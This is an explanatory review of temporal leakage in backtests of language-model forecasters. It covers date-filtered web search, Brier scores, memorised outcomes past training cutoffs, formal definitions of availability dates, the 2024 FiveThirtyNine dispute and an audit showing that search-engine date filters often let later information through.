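# Temporal leakage from retrieved documents in evaluations of language models

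## Testing a model that can search on events already decided

Researchers often test how well a language model predicts events by asking it about events that have already happened and having it answer as though it were at some earlier date, the reference date. If the model can search the web while it answers, the search may return a page with information from after the reference date. The model can then copy the outcome from the page, and the answer will look like foresight. Temporal leakage is the use of information that was not yet public at the reference date. It is called retrieval leakage when the information comes from documents that the model fetches while answering.

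### How a model searches

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting system that starts from a question, such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would achieve liftoff before 1 May 2023. A language model turns the question into search queries, some direct and some aimed at sub-questions (for an election, campaign finances as well as polls). News services return matching articles. Another model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops the low scorers and summarises the rest. The best summaries go into the prompt in order of relevance, after the question and the rules for settling it. The forecasting model then writes a rationale and gives a probability. The system repeats this step several times and averages the results, leaving out the extremes.

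Newer systems leave more of the searching to the model. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for search with its Claude models, describes how the model decides whether to search, searches again if it needs to, and then writes an answer that cites its sources. A developer can cap the number of searches, restrict them to certain websites or supply the user's location. The documentation lists no setting for limiting results by date, although each result has a field for when the site was last updated.

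Letting a model draw on retrieved documents when it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) describes it in terms of probability. In slightly simplified form, a model without search gives an answer y to a question x with probability p_θ(y | x), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. With search, the probability becomes p_θ(y | x, z), where z is the retrieved documents. Anything in z can affect the answer, including things nobody knew on the reference date.

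### Why evaluators use past events

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask it about future events and wait for the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard but adds that it can take months or years. The questions that Halawi and colleagues collected took 42 days on average to settle, and many questions on forecasting websites concern the next decade. Live benchmarks test models this way, including ForecastBench, which releases new questions every two weeks according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). But waiting for outcomes is too slow for a developer who wants to know within a few days whether a change to the search step helped.

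Evaluators run backtests, which test a model on events whose outcomes are already known. The model is meant to use only what was known at the reference date. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compares this to the way traders have long tested strategies on recorded prices. Past questions can also allow a comparison with human forecasters. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, record the price on each earlier day. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) scores models against that price as well as the outcome, since traders arrived at the price from what was public at the time.

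The Starship question shows what a backtest involves. Halawi and colleagues gave each question up to five reference dates, using the rule

r_k = b + (c − b − 1)^(k/5), for k = 1 to 5,

where b is the day the question opened and c the day it was due to close. This question opened on 17 April 2023 and was due to close on 30 April, so the dates fall about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after the opening. The rocket lifted off on 20 April. That rules out the last three dates, because by then there was nothing left to forecast. At each of the other two, the system should see only articles published between the opening of the question and that date.

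The rule counts from the planned closing day, regardless of when the question was actually settled. A question of the form "will this happen by then" can settle early only if the answer is yes, so reference dates based on the settlement day would have revealed some information about the outcome.

### Forecasting an event and explaining a movement

A backtest of this kind produces a probability that anyone can check. In a related task, the model has to explain why a share price or a freight rate moved, usually after searching the news. *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024) calls this task etiological reasoning and treats it separately from forecasting. Given a series of values, the model should assign a higher probability to a correct description of how the series came about than to an incorrect one.

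Commercial products already do something close to this. Robinhood's *Cortex Digests*, a feature of its share-trading app, uses breaking news, analyst ratings and market data to summarise what may be driving a stock's price. Models also explain forecasts. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) had a model justify one-week forecasts of the NASDAQ-100 share index using the previous month of prices and outside evidence such as unemployment figures.

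Both tasks leak in the same way. Suppose a model has to explain a fall in a share price from what was public on the afternoon of the fall, and the search returns an article from the next morning under the headline "Shares drop on weak sales". The article contains the direction of the movement and a ready-made reason for it, and the model need only repeat them. Such articles are common: much web news about listed firms appears after, and about, the price move it reports, as Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Track or Follow?*

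An evaluator can check a forecast against the outcome, but the quality of an explanation "lacks a clear ground truth", according to Mundhra and colleagues, who judged explanations by readability, logical consistency and persuasiveness. An explanation copied from the next day's newspaper could do well on all three, so a leak may be harder to notice than in forecasting, where an implausibly good score at least raises suspicion.

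### The Brier score

The usual measure of a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score. For n questions with stated probabilities f and outcomes o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is the average of the squared differences:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better. Zero means that every forecast was both certain and right. Take a forecaster who answers three questions:

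| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference | Squared difference for a forecast of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.137 | 0.25 |

Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so papers use that number as the mark of no skill. If the forecaster finds an article showing that event B, one of the three events, never took place, and lowers the forecast for it from 0.6 to 0.02, the squared difference for B drops to 0.0004. The average then falls from 0.137, which is decent, to 0.017, which is nearly perfect.

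The score has a further property that bears on leaks. If an event has a true probability p, a forecaster who states f can expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero when the forecaster states the true probability, so stating it gives the best expected score. No choice of f removes the second term. For events that had a 70% probability given the evidence available at the time, the best achievable average score is 0.21. A model that averages 0.05 on a large set of such questions has either been extraordinarily lucky or used better evidence than was available then.

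Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, because question sets differ in difficulty. The human crowd scored 0.149 on the questions of Halawi and colleagues. Opening market prices scored 0.215 in ForecastGym, where Tao and colleagues had removed most of the easy questions by excluding every market priced below 10% or above 90%. Some papers also calculate the score by adding up the squared differences over all possible outcomes. This doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

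### Two routes for the future to get in

In the notation p_θ(y | x, z), knowledge of an outcome can be in the documents z or the parameters θ. A memorised outcome is one the model learned in training, so it is in the parameters and the model can repeat it without a document. Ye and colleagues give the example of the 2022 football World Cup. A model asked today who will win it names Argentina with near-certainty, because its training data include accounts written after the tournament.

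Memory can also help when a question doesn't depend on a single famous fact. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave a model only a company's ticker symbol and the relevant dates, and asked which way the share price would react to an earnings announcement. The model was right for 59.2% of announcements from before its training cutoff, the date its training data is said to end, and for 53.3% of later ones, which is close to chance. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could recall exact values of economic and financial series from before the training cutoff, even when instructed to respect the historical date.

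The standard remedy is to test only on events after the training cutoff, because a model cannot have memorised an event that happened after its developers stopped collecting text. The evidence mostly supports this. In *MemTrial* (2026), every model tested could recall the returns of broad classes of investment when given only a date before its training cutoff, but hardly any could for later dates.

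A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 which, once they told it that the cutoff was in November, gave the date and place of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, since the press had discussed a possible visit in October. They advise leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release, when its parameters no longer change. A question that is safe for one model may still be unsafe for later models, because they are trained on more recent text.

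Testing a model on events later than its training cutoff does not prevent leakage from retrieved documents, because the search takes place on the day of the test, when the outcome is already on the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all later than the training cutoff of the model gpt-oss-120b. Without any documents, the model had a Brier score of 0.244 (lower is better), barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% throughout, so memory was contributing almost nothing. With pages free of later information, it scored 0.242. With pages that had passed Google's date filter but strongly indicated or stated the outcome, it scored 0.108. The study used only questions for which at least one page gave the answer away, so this result measures the effect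 of leaks where they occur, but not how often they occur.

### From a dated corpus to date-filtered search

The first backtests of language models used stored text. For *ForecastQA*, Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020) wrote 10,392 forecasting questions with the help of crowdworkers and limited the news text that a model could consult for each. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) introduced Autocast, which pairs 6,707 questions from public forecasting tournaments with more than 200 gigabytes of news from 2016 to mid-2022, arranged by publication date. They stated that to imitate a forecast made at time t, a model must be trained only on text from before t and may receive newer information only up to the date at which it forecasts. These conditions address the two routes of leakage, training text and retrieved documents. The best model at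 the time answered 65% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the human crowd.

Autocast organized its documents by date, but its test questions had all resolved by mid-2022. GPT-4o, with a training cutoff of October 2023, had potentially seen all the answers, and Hsieh and colleagues called such question sets outdated for that reason. Newer questions required newer documents, and the convenient source was a live search engine or news service with a date filter, which is meant to return only pages from before a chosen date.

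Three systems that worked this way in 2024 drew attention because their accuracy came close to that of human crowds. Halawi and colleagues queried news services for articles from before each reference date and reached a Brier score of 0.179, still behind the crowd's 0.149. Hsieh and colleagues collected 201 questions on 15 April 2024, restricted Google to pages from before that day, and reported a Brier score of 0.169, against 0.172 for the crowd. In September, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, a system with access only to articles published before a certain date. On 177 past events from the forecasting site Metaculus, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the crowd.

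The last two margins are very small. A difference of 0.003 over 201 questions adds up to about 0.6 of squared error, which is less than the error from a single forecast of 20% for an event that then happened. A difference of 0.7 percentage points over 177 events is little more than one event. Retrieving an article published after the reference date on one or two questions would be enough to produce either lead. The human forecasters answered before the events, so they could not have read such an article.

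## What counts as a leak: when an event happened and when it could be known

A company can close its books in December and publish the results in February. An evaluator who sorts information by the date of the event would let a model use those results in January, when only the company's own staff had seen them. To tell whether a piece of information leaks, one has to keep apart five dates that search results and data files often run together:

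- the date of the event, or the end of the period that a figure describes
- the availability date, when the public could first have known of it
- the date printed on the page
- the date on which someone last edited the page
- the reference date, at which the model should stand

Whether information counts as a leak depends only on its availability date and the reference date. Other dates are clues to the availability date, and they can mislead. El Lahib and colleagues found a page that gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned Finland's 2023 entry into NATO. Most of such a page may be old and harmless, so it makes more sense to check individual statements for leaks than to classify whole pages.

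### The formal test

The idea of leakage is older than language models. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defined it as the introduction of information about the target that should not be "legitimately available", but did not settle what is legitimate. For backtests, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) settles this by comparing dates.

They split a model's rationale into single checkable claims and write K(t) for everything publicly known by time t. Public knowledge only accumulates, so K(t₁) is contained in K(t₂) whenever t₁ ≤ t₂. The availability date of a claim c is then

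τ(c) = inf { t : c ∈ K(t), or c is derivable from K(t) },

which is the earliest time at which the claim was public or followed from what was public. If t_ref is the reference date, the claim leaks if and only if

τ(c) > t_ref.

Definitions and other timeless truths have τ(c) = −∞ and never leak. A statement of the outcome the model must forecast always leaks, because the reference date is before the event.

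Most claims fall between these extremes, and someone has to find their dates. Zhang and colleagues give a rule for each type of claim, including these:

| Type of claim | Example | Date that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Apple's revenue in its 2019 financial year | The day of public release, such as the filing of the annual report |
| Comparison | Boeing's debt-to-equity ratio exceeded that of Airbus | The later of the dates of the two figures |
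| Event | Microsoft won a large cloud contract | The day of the event, or of its announcement if it went unreported |
| Content of a publication | A Reuters article gave Ford's market share | The day of publication |

The date when a claim could first be known, its availability date, often differs from the date the claim mentions. For example, the basketball player Kevin Durant averaged 26.0 points per game in the 2018–19 season, but that average became final only in April 2019, so its availability date is April 2019.

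The rule for comparisons shows why the definition includes claims that could be derived, even if nobody had published them. Anyone with the balance sheets of both Boeing and Airbus could have compared the two companies, so the comparison itself doesn't need to have been published. Without this clause, a model would count as leaking whenever it reached a conclusion that nobody had published. The clause is hard to apply to longer chains of reasoning. In practice, Zhang and colleagues search for the earliest public source of a claim, so a sound inference first published after the reference date could still count as a leak.

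They also resolve vague dates strictly, treating "2023" as 31 December 2023. This catches more leaks but also causes false alarms. With a reference date in July 2023, a fact from February fails the test if it is dated only by year. An evaluator also cannot rely on the dates that a model supplies. On the question of whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for his 2018 tweet about buying out Tesla, with a reference date of 1 September, one model cited a settlement with the US financial regulator and dated it to late August, but the settlement came on 29 September.

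A claim that becomes public on the reference date passes the test, which matters when an evaluation depends on the time of day. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that read company news can anticipate share prices, and the models made one of their decisions at 9:15 in the morning. The researchers counted an article as available from its time stamp or, if the stamp gave only an hour or a day, from the end of that hour or day. An article stamped "3 March" therefore could not be used for the 9:15 decision on 3 March.

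### An inflation figure with three reference dates

In an invented example, a country's statistics office publishes January's inflation rate as 3.1% on 12 February and revises it to 2.9% on 12 March. An evaluator asks a model to forecast the January rate as of 31 January. The table shows what the model may use at that reference date and what it could have used at two later ones.

| Information | Availability date | At 31 January | At 20 February | At 20 March |
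|---|---|---|---|---|
| December inflation, 3.0% | 14 January | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| Economists' forecast for January, 3.2% | 27 January | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| January inflation, first figure, 3.1% | 12 February | Leak | Usable | Usable |
| January inflation, revised figure, 2.9% | 12 March | Leak | Leak | Usable |

On 31 January the month is over and shops have already charged every price that goes into the figure, but both versions of the figure still leak. An evaluator can easily miss this in a data file where the row labelled "January" contains 2.9, because keeping all rows up to January gives the model the answer. If the model instead estimates a rate of 3.1% from prices that shops advertised during January, nothing leaks, because the estimate could be derived from public information.

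A revised web page can leak a later figure at the middle reference date, 20 February. Suppose the office published its page on 12 February and overwrote the figure in March without changing the date at the top. An evaluator who relied on that date would allow the page, and the model would find the revised figure of 2.9%, which nobody outside the office could have known until three weeks after the reference date.

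Point-in-time data avoids this by storing 3.1% and 2.9% as separate entries, each with its own availability date. Feng and colleagues' trading system reads economic series in this form. It also accepts a news item only if it was created and last updated before the decision.

### Text that precedes, lags or postdates the series

Text about a time series can come before the value it relates to, as a weather forecast comes before the next day's electricity demand. It can also come after the value but before the reference date. If it comes after the reference date, any information in it that wasn't available by that date is a leak.

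Whether lagging text is legitimate depends on the task. A newspaper report on Tuesday about Monday's fall in a share price is legitimate evidence for a model that forecasts Thursday's price from what was public on Wednesday. Mundhra and colleagues, for example, gave their model analysts' reports on earlier movements of the NASDAQ-100. But the Tuesday report is a leak if the model has to forecast Monday's closing price from what was public on Monday morning.

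Text that lags behind events can be a problem even when it arrives in time, depending on how the evaluator scores the answers. Feng and colleagues had their system choose its shares at the end of each week, when the week's news was already public, so its trades involved no look-ahead. To test whether the model understood each article, they also compared its judgment with the share's return on the day of the event and the next trading day. Part of that return could have come before the article appeared, so a model could agree with the market simply by repeating the price move that the article reported. They therefore also measured returns from the first trade after publication.

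*Fidel-TS* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series with the help of text, defines description leakage as text that explicitly states the value the model has to predict. It distinguishes this from temporal leakage, where the text was published after the event. The two often coincide, as in a next-day report that contains the closing price.

Their example of description leakage, the sentence "Energy supply will be increased", shows that the two can also differ. If a government announced the increase before the reference date, any forecaster at the time could have used it, so the sentence is not a leak by the test of Zhang and colleagues. There may still be a good reason to remove it if the benchmark is meant to test what a model can extract from the numbers, because the announcement makes the numbers unnecessary. Removing it would then be a decision about which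 skill to test, since a forecast based on the announcement is still legitimate.

Xu and colleagues admit only text whose timing they can verify, such as weather forecasts and planned changes to a building's controls. Weather forecasts describe the future, and one of the benchmark's datasets pairs weather text with atmospheric measurements from Jena in Germany. A strict ban on describing the outcome would probably exclude such text, so they seem to decide what to admit mainly by its date.

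In an explanation task, the model can usually tell that the price fell without being told, so a description of the fall does harm by also giving the cause.

### Whether an explanation may use later documents

A historian explaining a bank's collapse uses the official inquiry even if it reported two years later, because the aim is to find the true cause and much of the evidence comes out late, in court testimony, released minutes or corrected accounts. Financial economists also use hindsight. Dehkordi and colleagues cite research by Kelly and others that explains market returns using the reasons given in daily market summaries. Someone who asks an app why a share fell yesterday presumably wants it to use this morning's news.

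The objection is that such an explanation is no evidence that the model can infer causes from data. A model that copies "weak sales" from the next morning's article may well be right, but it could have given that answer without using the series.

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar question. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, sets out the usual distinction: a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Many philosophers think that successful prediction gives a hypothesis more support than accommodation does. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* discusses a reason that goes back to John Maynard Keynes. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before testing it usually has some other ground for it, while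 a hypothesis built merely to fit the data lacks that independent support.

According to *State of the field*, a review of the debate, even those who favour prediction largely agree that accommodated evidence gives some support. They also no longer require that the evidence be unknown when the theory is proposed, only that the scientists did not take it into account in constructing the theory. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own.

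Copying from an article is a weaker achievement than accommodation, since a person who builds a hypothesis to fit the data has at least examined the data. It is also hard to tell what information a language model used to form its hypothesis. If its documents included the next day's article, an evaluator can't easily establish that the model worked out the cause without it.

Whether later documents count as leaks therefore depends on what the explanation is meant to show. They are admissible, and sometimes indispensable, as evidence that weak sales caused the fall. They are leaks if the explanation is meant to show that the model can work out why prices fall. Mundhra and colleagues require a grounded explanation to have verifiable evidence for each claim, but checking for this doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a copied explanation also has a source.

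A historian can use a later document as evidence of what caused an event, but people can't have acted on information they only learned afterwards. If bond prices in the invented country jumped on 12 February, traders were reacting to an inflation rate of 3.1%, and an explanation that cites the later revised rate of 2.9% is wrong. Anyone explaining a market movement therefore needs availability dates, even if they aren't running a backtest.

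Later documents can also help an evaluator without leaking, if the model never sees them. Feng and colleagues checked a model's classifications of events in news articles against the filings that US companies must make about important events, including filings from the day after the article. An evaluator could similarly ask a model to explain a price movement using only what was public at the reference date, then compare its answer with accounts published later. Those accounts would be an imperfect answer key, because journalists can also be wrong about why prices moved.

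### Hard cases

Paleka and colleagues note that in 2002 the energy company Enron drastically changed the earnings it had reported for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer hold the original numbers. If a model is evaluated as of a date in 2000, the restated earnings for 1999 are a leak and the original ones are not, although the original ones were misleading. The test is whether the information was public by that date, whether or not it was true. What Enron's managers knew privately doesn't count as public. The original earnings can be described as "public knowledge", even though nobody can know something false, if the knowledge is that Enron *reported* them.

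A forecast published before the reference date passes the test, however accurate it turns out to be, but it can still spoil a comparison between a model and human forecasters. Since May 2023, users of the prediction market Manifold have been betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model with access to such pages can copy the crowd's probability. Matching the crowd is then weak evidence of the model's own ability, even though the model used no information from after the reference date.

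A complete chronology can reveal that an event did not happen by omitting it. One question that El Lahib and colleagues examined, opened in October 2021, asked whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. Google's date filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran from 1951 to 2025 and mentioned no war. The timeline implies that no war occurred, and the availability date of that implied claim is 2025. A checker who tests only the written sentences will miss this leak. El Lahib and colleagues gave such pages at most 3 on their severity scale of 0 to 4, to avoid reading too much into an omission.

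The next-day article about a price fall obviously leaks when it reports the fall, but removing that sentence may not be enough. Suppose the rest of the article discusses a sales report from the previous week. Every fact in that discussion was public before the fall, but the journalist chose this report over dozens of other facts because the price had fallen, and that choice points the model to a cause. Dehkordi and colleagues excluded all articles explaining a share's movement. They also excluded running market stories that editors update in place, because these can contain information from after their time stamp.

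A search engine can make the same kind of choice with an article that is entirely old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, a prominent result explained how the US Electoral College works. That would be a strange result for a calendar date unless the ranking reflected the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. The date limit restricts which pages can appear, but today's algorithms still rank them. Paleka and colleagues can only infer that later events influenced these results, but the inference is reasonable.

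Even without retrieved documents, the choice of question can leak an answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that includes a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model with access to the date of the backtest could deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues had settled early in a way that allows such deductions. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could be settled early only if the answer was yes.

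### A definition that covers selection, and why no program can always apply it

Testing claims one at a time misses leaks caused by which documents are selected. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, offers a definition that includes these leaks. The definition applies to the whole pipeline, from the stored data to a decision.

A pipeline is free of look-ahead if, for any time t, changing only the data that become available after t never changes its decision at t. For the search for "jan 6", the relevant comparison is a world with the same web up to 2020 but no attack on the Capitol. If the search would have returned different old articles in that world, and the model's forecast would have changed as a result, the pipeline looks ahead.

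The definition comes from computer security, where a system satisfies non-interference if secret data do not affect what ordinary users can see. Fonseca treats future data as the secret data.

Fonseca shows that if a pipeline may compute an item's availability date from the data themselves, no program can decide for every pipeline whether it is free of look-ahead. The proof turns this question into the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish.

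For any program, we can build a pipeline that simulates it, one step per day. Each day the pipeline checks whether the program has finished. If it has, the pipeline relabels tomorrow's value of some series as available today and uses it in today's decision. Otherwise, it does neither. This pipeline looks ahead if and only if the program eventually finishes. A checker that could correctly determine whether any pipeline looks ahead could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

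If a pipeline looks ahead, a tester who keeps trying dates and pairs of inputs will eventually find a case where the decisions differ. Until that happens, the tester can't tell whether the pipeline is clean or the right case hasn't been tried yet, no matter how long the search has run.

The proof depends on letting data values determine when other data become available, which ordinary pipelines don't need to do. A statistics office, for example, fixes its release dates in advance, and they don't change with the inflation figure. Fonseca therefore considers a restricted class of pipelines, in which an availability date may depend only on the time of the decision, fixed dates, fixed delays and the availability dates of other items, including the earliest or latest of several.

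For this class, a checker can go through the pipeline once and record, for each intermediate result, the latest availability date of anything that fed into it. In the invented country, the average of the December and January inflation rates combines figures from 14 January and 12 February, so its date is 12 February and the checker rejects its use on 31 January. If a step relabels the January figure with 31 January, the checker still keeps 12 February. When a step reads an archive as it stood on a certain date, the checker gives the result that date, because the step can return only what was available by then. For example, a request for the January rate as of 20 February returns 3.1%. Fonseca treats document retrieval in the same way.

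The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the date expressions stay simple. Fonseca's measurements on pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps closely match this.

If the checker accepts a pipeline, the pipeline is free of look-ahead. A rejection is less conclusive, because the checker doesn't examine what the arithmetic does with a later value. It rejects a pipeline that subtracts a future value from itself, for instance, although the result is always zero. So linear time buys a cautious check, rather than an exact answer for every pipeline in the class. Fonseca tried it on 53 pipelines, nearly all of them constructed to be difficult:

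| Method | Leaks missed, out of 33 | Clean pipelines rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca's checker | 0 | 15 |
| Running the pipeline twice at sampled dates | 18 | 0 |

These rates don't indicate how common such errors would be in practice, where pipelines are not designed to confuse a checker.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the availability dates, which Fonseca's checker accepts from the data source as correct. The checker can't inspect what a language model learned in training. For retrieval, it assumes that a search as of a given date returns only material available by then and selects it using no later information. A live search engine with a date filter would have to meet both conditions for the proof to apply to a backtest that uses it.

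## Why date-filtered search lets later information through

Phan and colleagues called their forecasting bot, FiveThirtyNine, superhuman because it matched the Metaculus crowd in a backtest. That comparison was fair only if the bot's searches returned nothing from after each reference date. Their technical report said they used the search engine's date cutoff "so as not to leak the answer to the model". Within days, readers were testing whether such a cutoff works.

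### The dispute over the 2024 backtests

One example of a test question in the announcement was whether Israel would carry out an attack on Iran before 1 May 2024. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version of the announcement posted on the forum LessWrong, described searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with the results limited to before 1 October 2023. The top result was dated 11 August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024. The publication date in the page's code was also from August 2022, so a program that checked only that field would have accepted the page. This was the first search the commenter tried, so such pages were probably not rare.

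The reader later checked the bot's code again and found that it also looked for tags giving the date an article was last updated. The bot might therefore have rejected this page, although the reader doubted that such tags are reliable. According to Paleka and colleagues, another filter discarded articles that obviously contained later information. The team said they had screened for leaks more rigorously than their critics assumed, but they had published little that would let outsiders check, and commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming* complained about this. The team also explained that by "superhuman" they meant "around crowd level in accuracy" and did not claim that the bot beat people in every respect.

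Danny Halawi, first author on the earlier forecasting system, tried to replicate the result by running FiveThirtyNine's code, with its own prompts and retrieval, on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot had a Brier score of 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. Its score was about halfway between the crowd's and that of a forecaster who answers 50% to every question. One reader thought the result was so poor that someone else should check the replication before anyone relied on it.

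Halawi attributed the original result to memorised outcomes. The team had assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, but the model could report that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, and Metaculus had a question about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) mentions that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November. The replication used later questions, which made memorised outcomes less likely, but kept the same retrieval. Its poor score is therefore evidence against the superhuman claim, but it doesn't show that documents leaked. If they did leak, the replication's score of 0.195 still overstates the system's forecasting ability.

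The documents may also have mattered little. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked ChatGPT, without giving it any articles, how likely China was to land on the moon before 2050, and got 85%, the same answer FiveThirtyNine gave. But no article could yet contain the outcome of that question, so the comparison can't show what FiveThirtyNine did with an article that contained the answer.

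FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, had a different criticism of the system of Hsieh and colleagues. It pointed out that the crowd's forecasts dated from 15 April 2024, while the model's came from an unspecified later date, so only Google's date range kept the outcomes out of the model's search results. Hsieh and colleagues wrote that they set this range to prevent leaks, but did not report when they ran the model. If they had run it on 15 April, the range would have had almost nothing to exclude. The questions were all due to settle within two weeks and the paper appeared in August, so reports of the outcomes had at most about four months to appear in the search results, which is ample time for news.

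FutureSearch also suspected that many of the markets had few traders, which would make the crowd easy to beat. In a sample rationale from the paper, the model invented its base rates because it found no relevant data, so in that case the search seems to have found nothing useful, leaked or otherwise.

FutureSearch declared a conflict of interest, because much of the company's work would be obsolete if a simple prompt could forecast better than people. It also withdrew one of its claims about Phan and colleagues after readers objected. Neither fact much weakens the criticism of date filters, since anyone can repeat the searches. But a search that returns one leaked page doesn't show how many such pages a forecasting system read, or how much they helped. Paleka and colleagues concede they have no proof that correcting the flaws they describe would lower the published scores.

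Forecasting systems have improved a great deal since 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the best systems are now probably about as accurate as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. ForecastBench's questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no search could have returned the outcomes. But the result is about newer systems, so it can't settle whether the 2024 backtests were sound.

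### An audit of two search engines

To measure how common the leaks are, El Lahib and colleagues collected 393 Metaculus questions that had settled between 2021 and 2025 and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries through Google and DuckDuckGo, using each engine's date filter to exclude pages dated after the day the question opened. Each engine returned roughly 100 pages per question, for a total of 38,879 from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

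The model gpt-oss-120b judged every page. It received the question, its background and rules, the outcome, the reference date and the page's text, and listed any information from after the reference date. It then scored the page by the most revealing item, on a scale from 0 to 4. The instructions explain the scale with an invented question about whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024, with a reference date in January 2021:

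| Score | Meaning | Example of later information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant | "Copyright 2024" |
| 1 | On the topic but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or an answer to part of the question | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | The official registry shows that X ratified in 2023 and that Y is not eligible |

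The filters failed on nearly every question. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one page reached each score:

| Worst page found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or higher | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Leaks are less frequent when counted by page. About a third of the pages contained some later information (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo), and much of it may have been harmless, such as a copyright notice. The figures by question are higher because one bad page in a hundred is enough to count the question as leaked. A forecasting system that reads ten pages would encounter fewer leaks than the table suggests.

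To check the judge, two people scored 134 of the documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge's score matched theirs for 76.1% of the documents, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For recognising pages that reveal the answer, the judge had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the judge's 4s that were correct with the share of true 4s that it found. These results are good, but they may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers had also used the human scores to check their instructions to the judge while refining them.

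Even a good judge can distort a count of questions with at least one bad page. Suppose it wrongly gives a 4 to one harmless page in 200, and its errors are independent. With 100 pages per question, it would then flag

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

of questions that had no such page at all. A sample of 134 documents is too small to rule out an error rate that low. In practice the errors probably cluster on certain questions, which would reduce the effect, and most of the disagreements were between neighbouring scores, so a false 4 would often be a true 3. There are errors in the other direction too. For long pages, the judge saw only the passages that seemed most relevant, up to 30 chunks of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and could have missed a leak elsewhere. The 41% is best read as a rough figure, but the conclusion that date filters often fail doesn't depend on its precision.

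Older reference dates leaked more:

| Year the question opened | Google pages with later information | DuckDuckGo pages with later information |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

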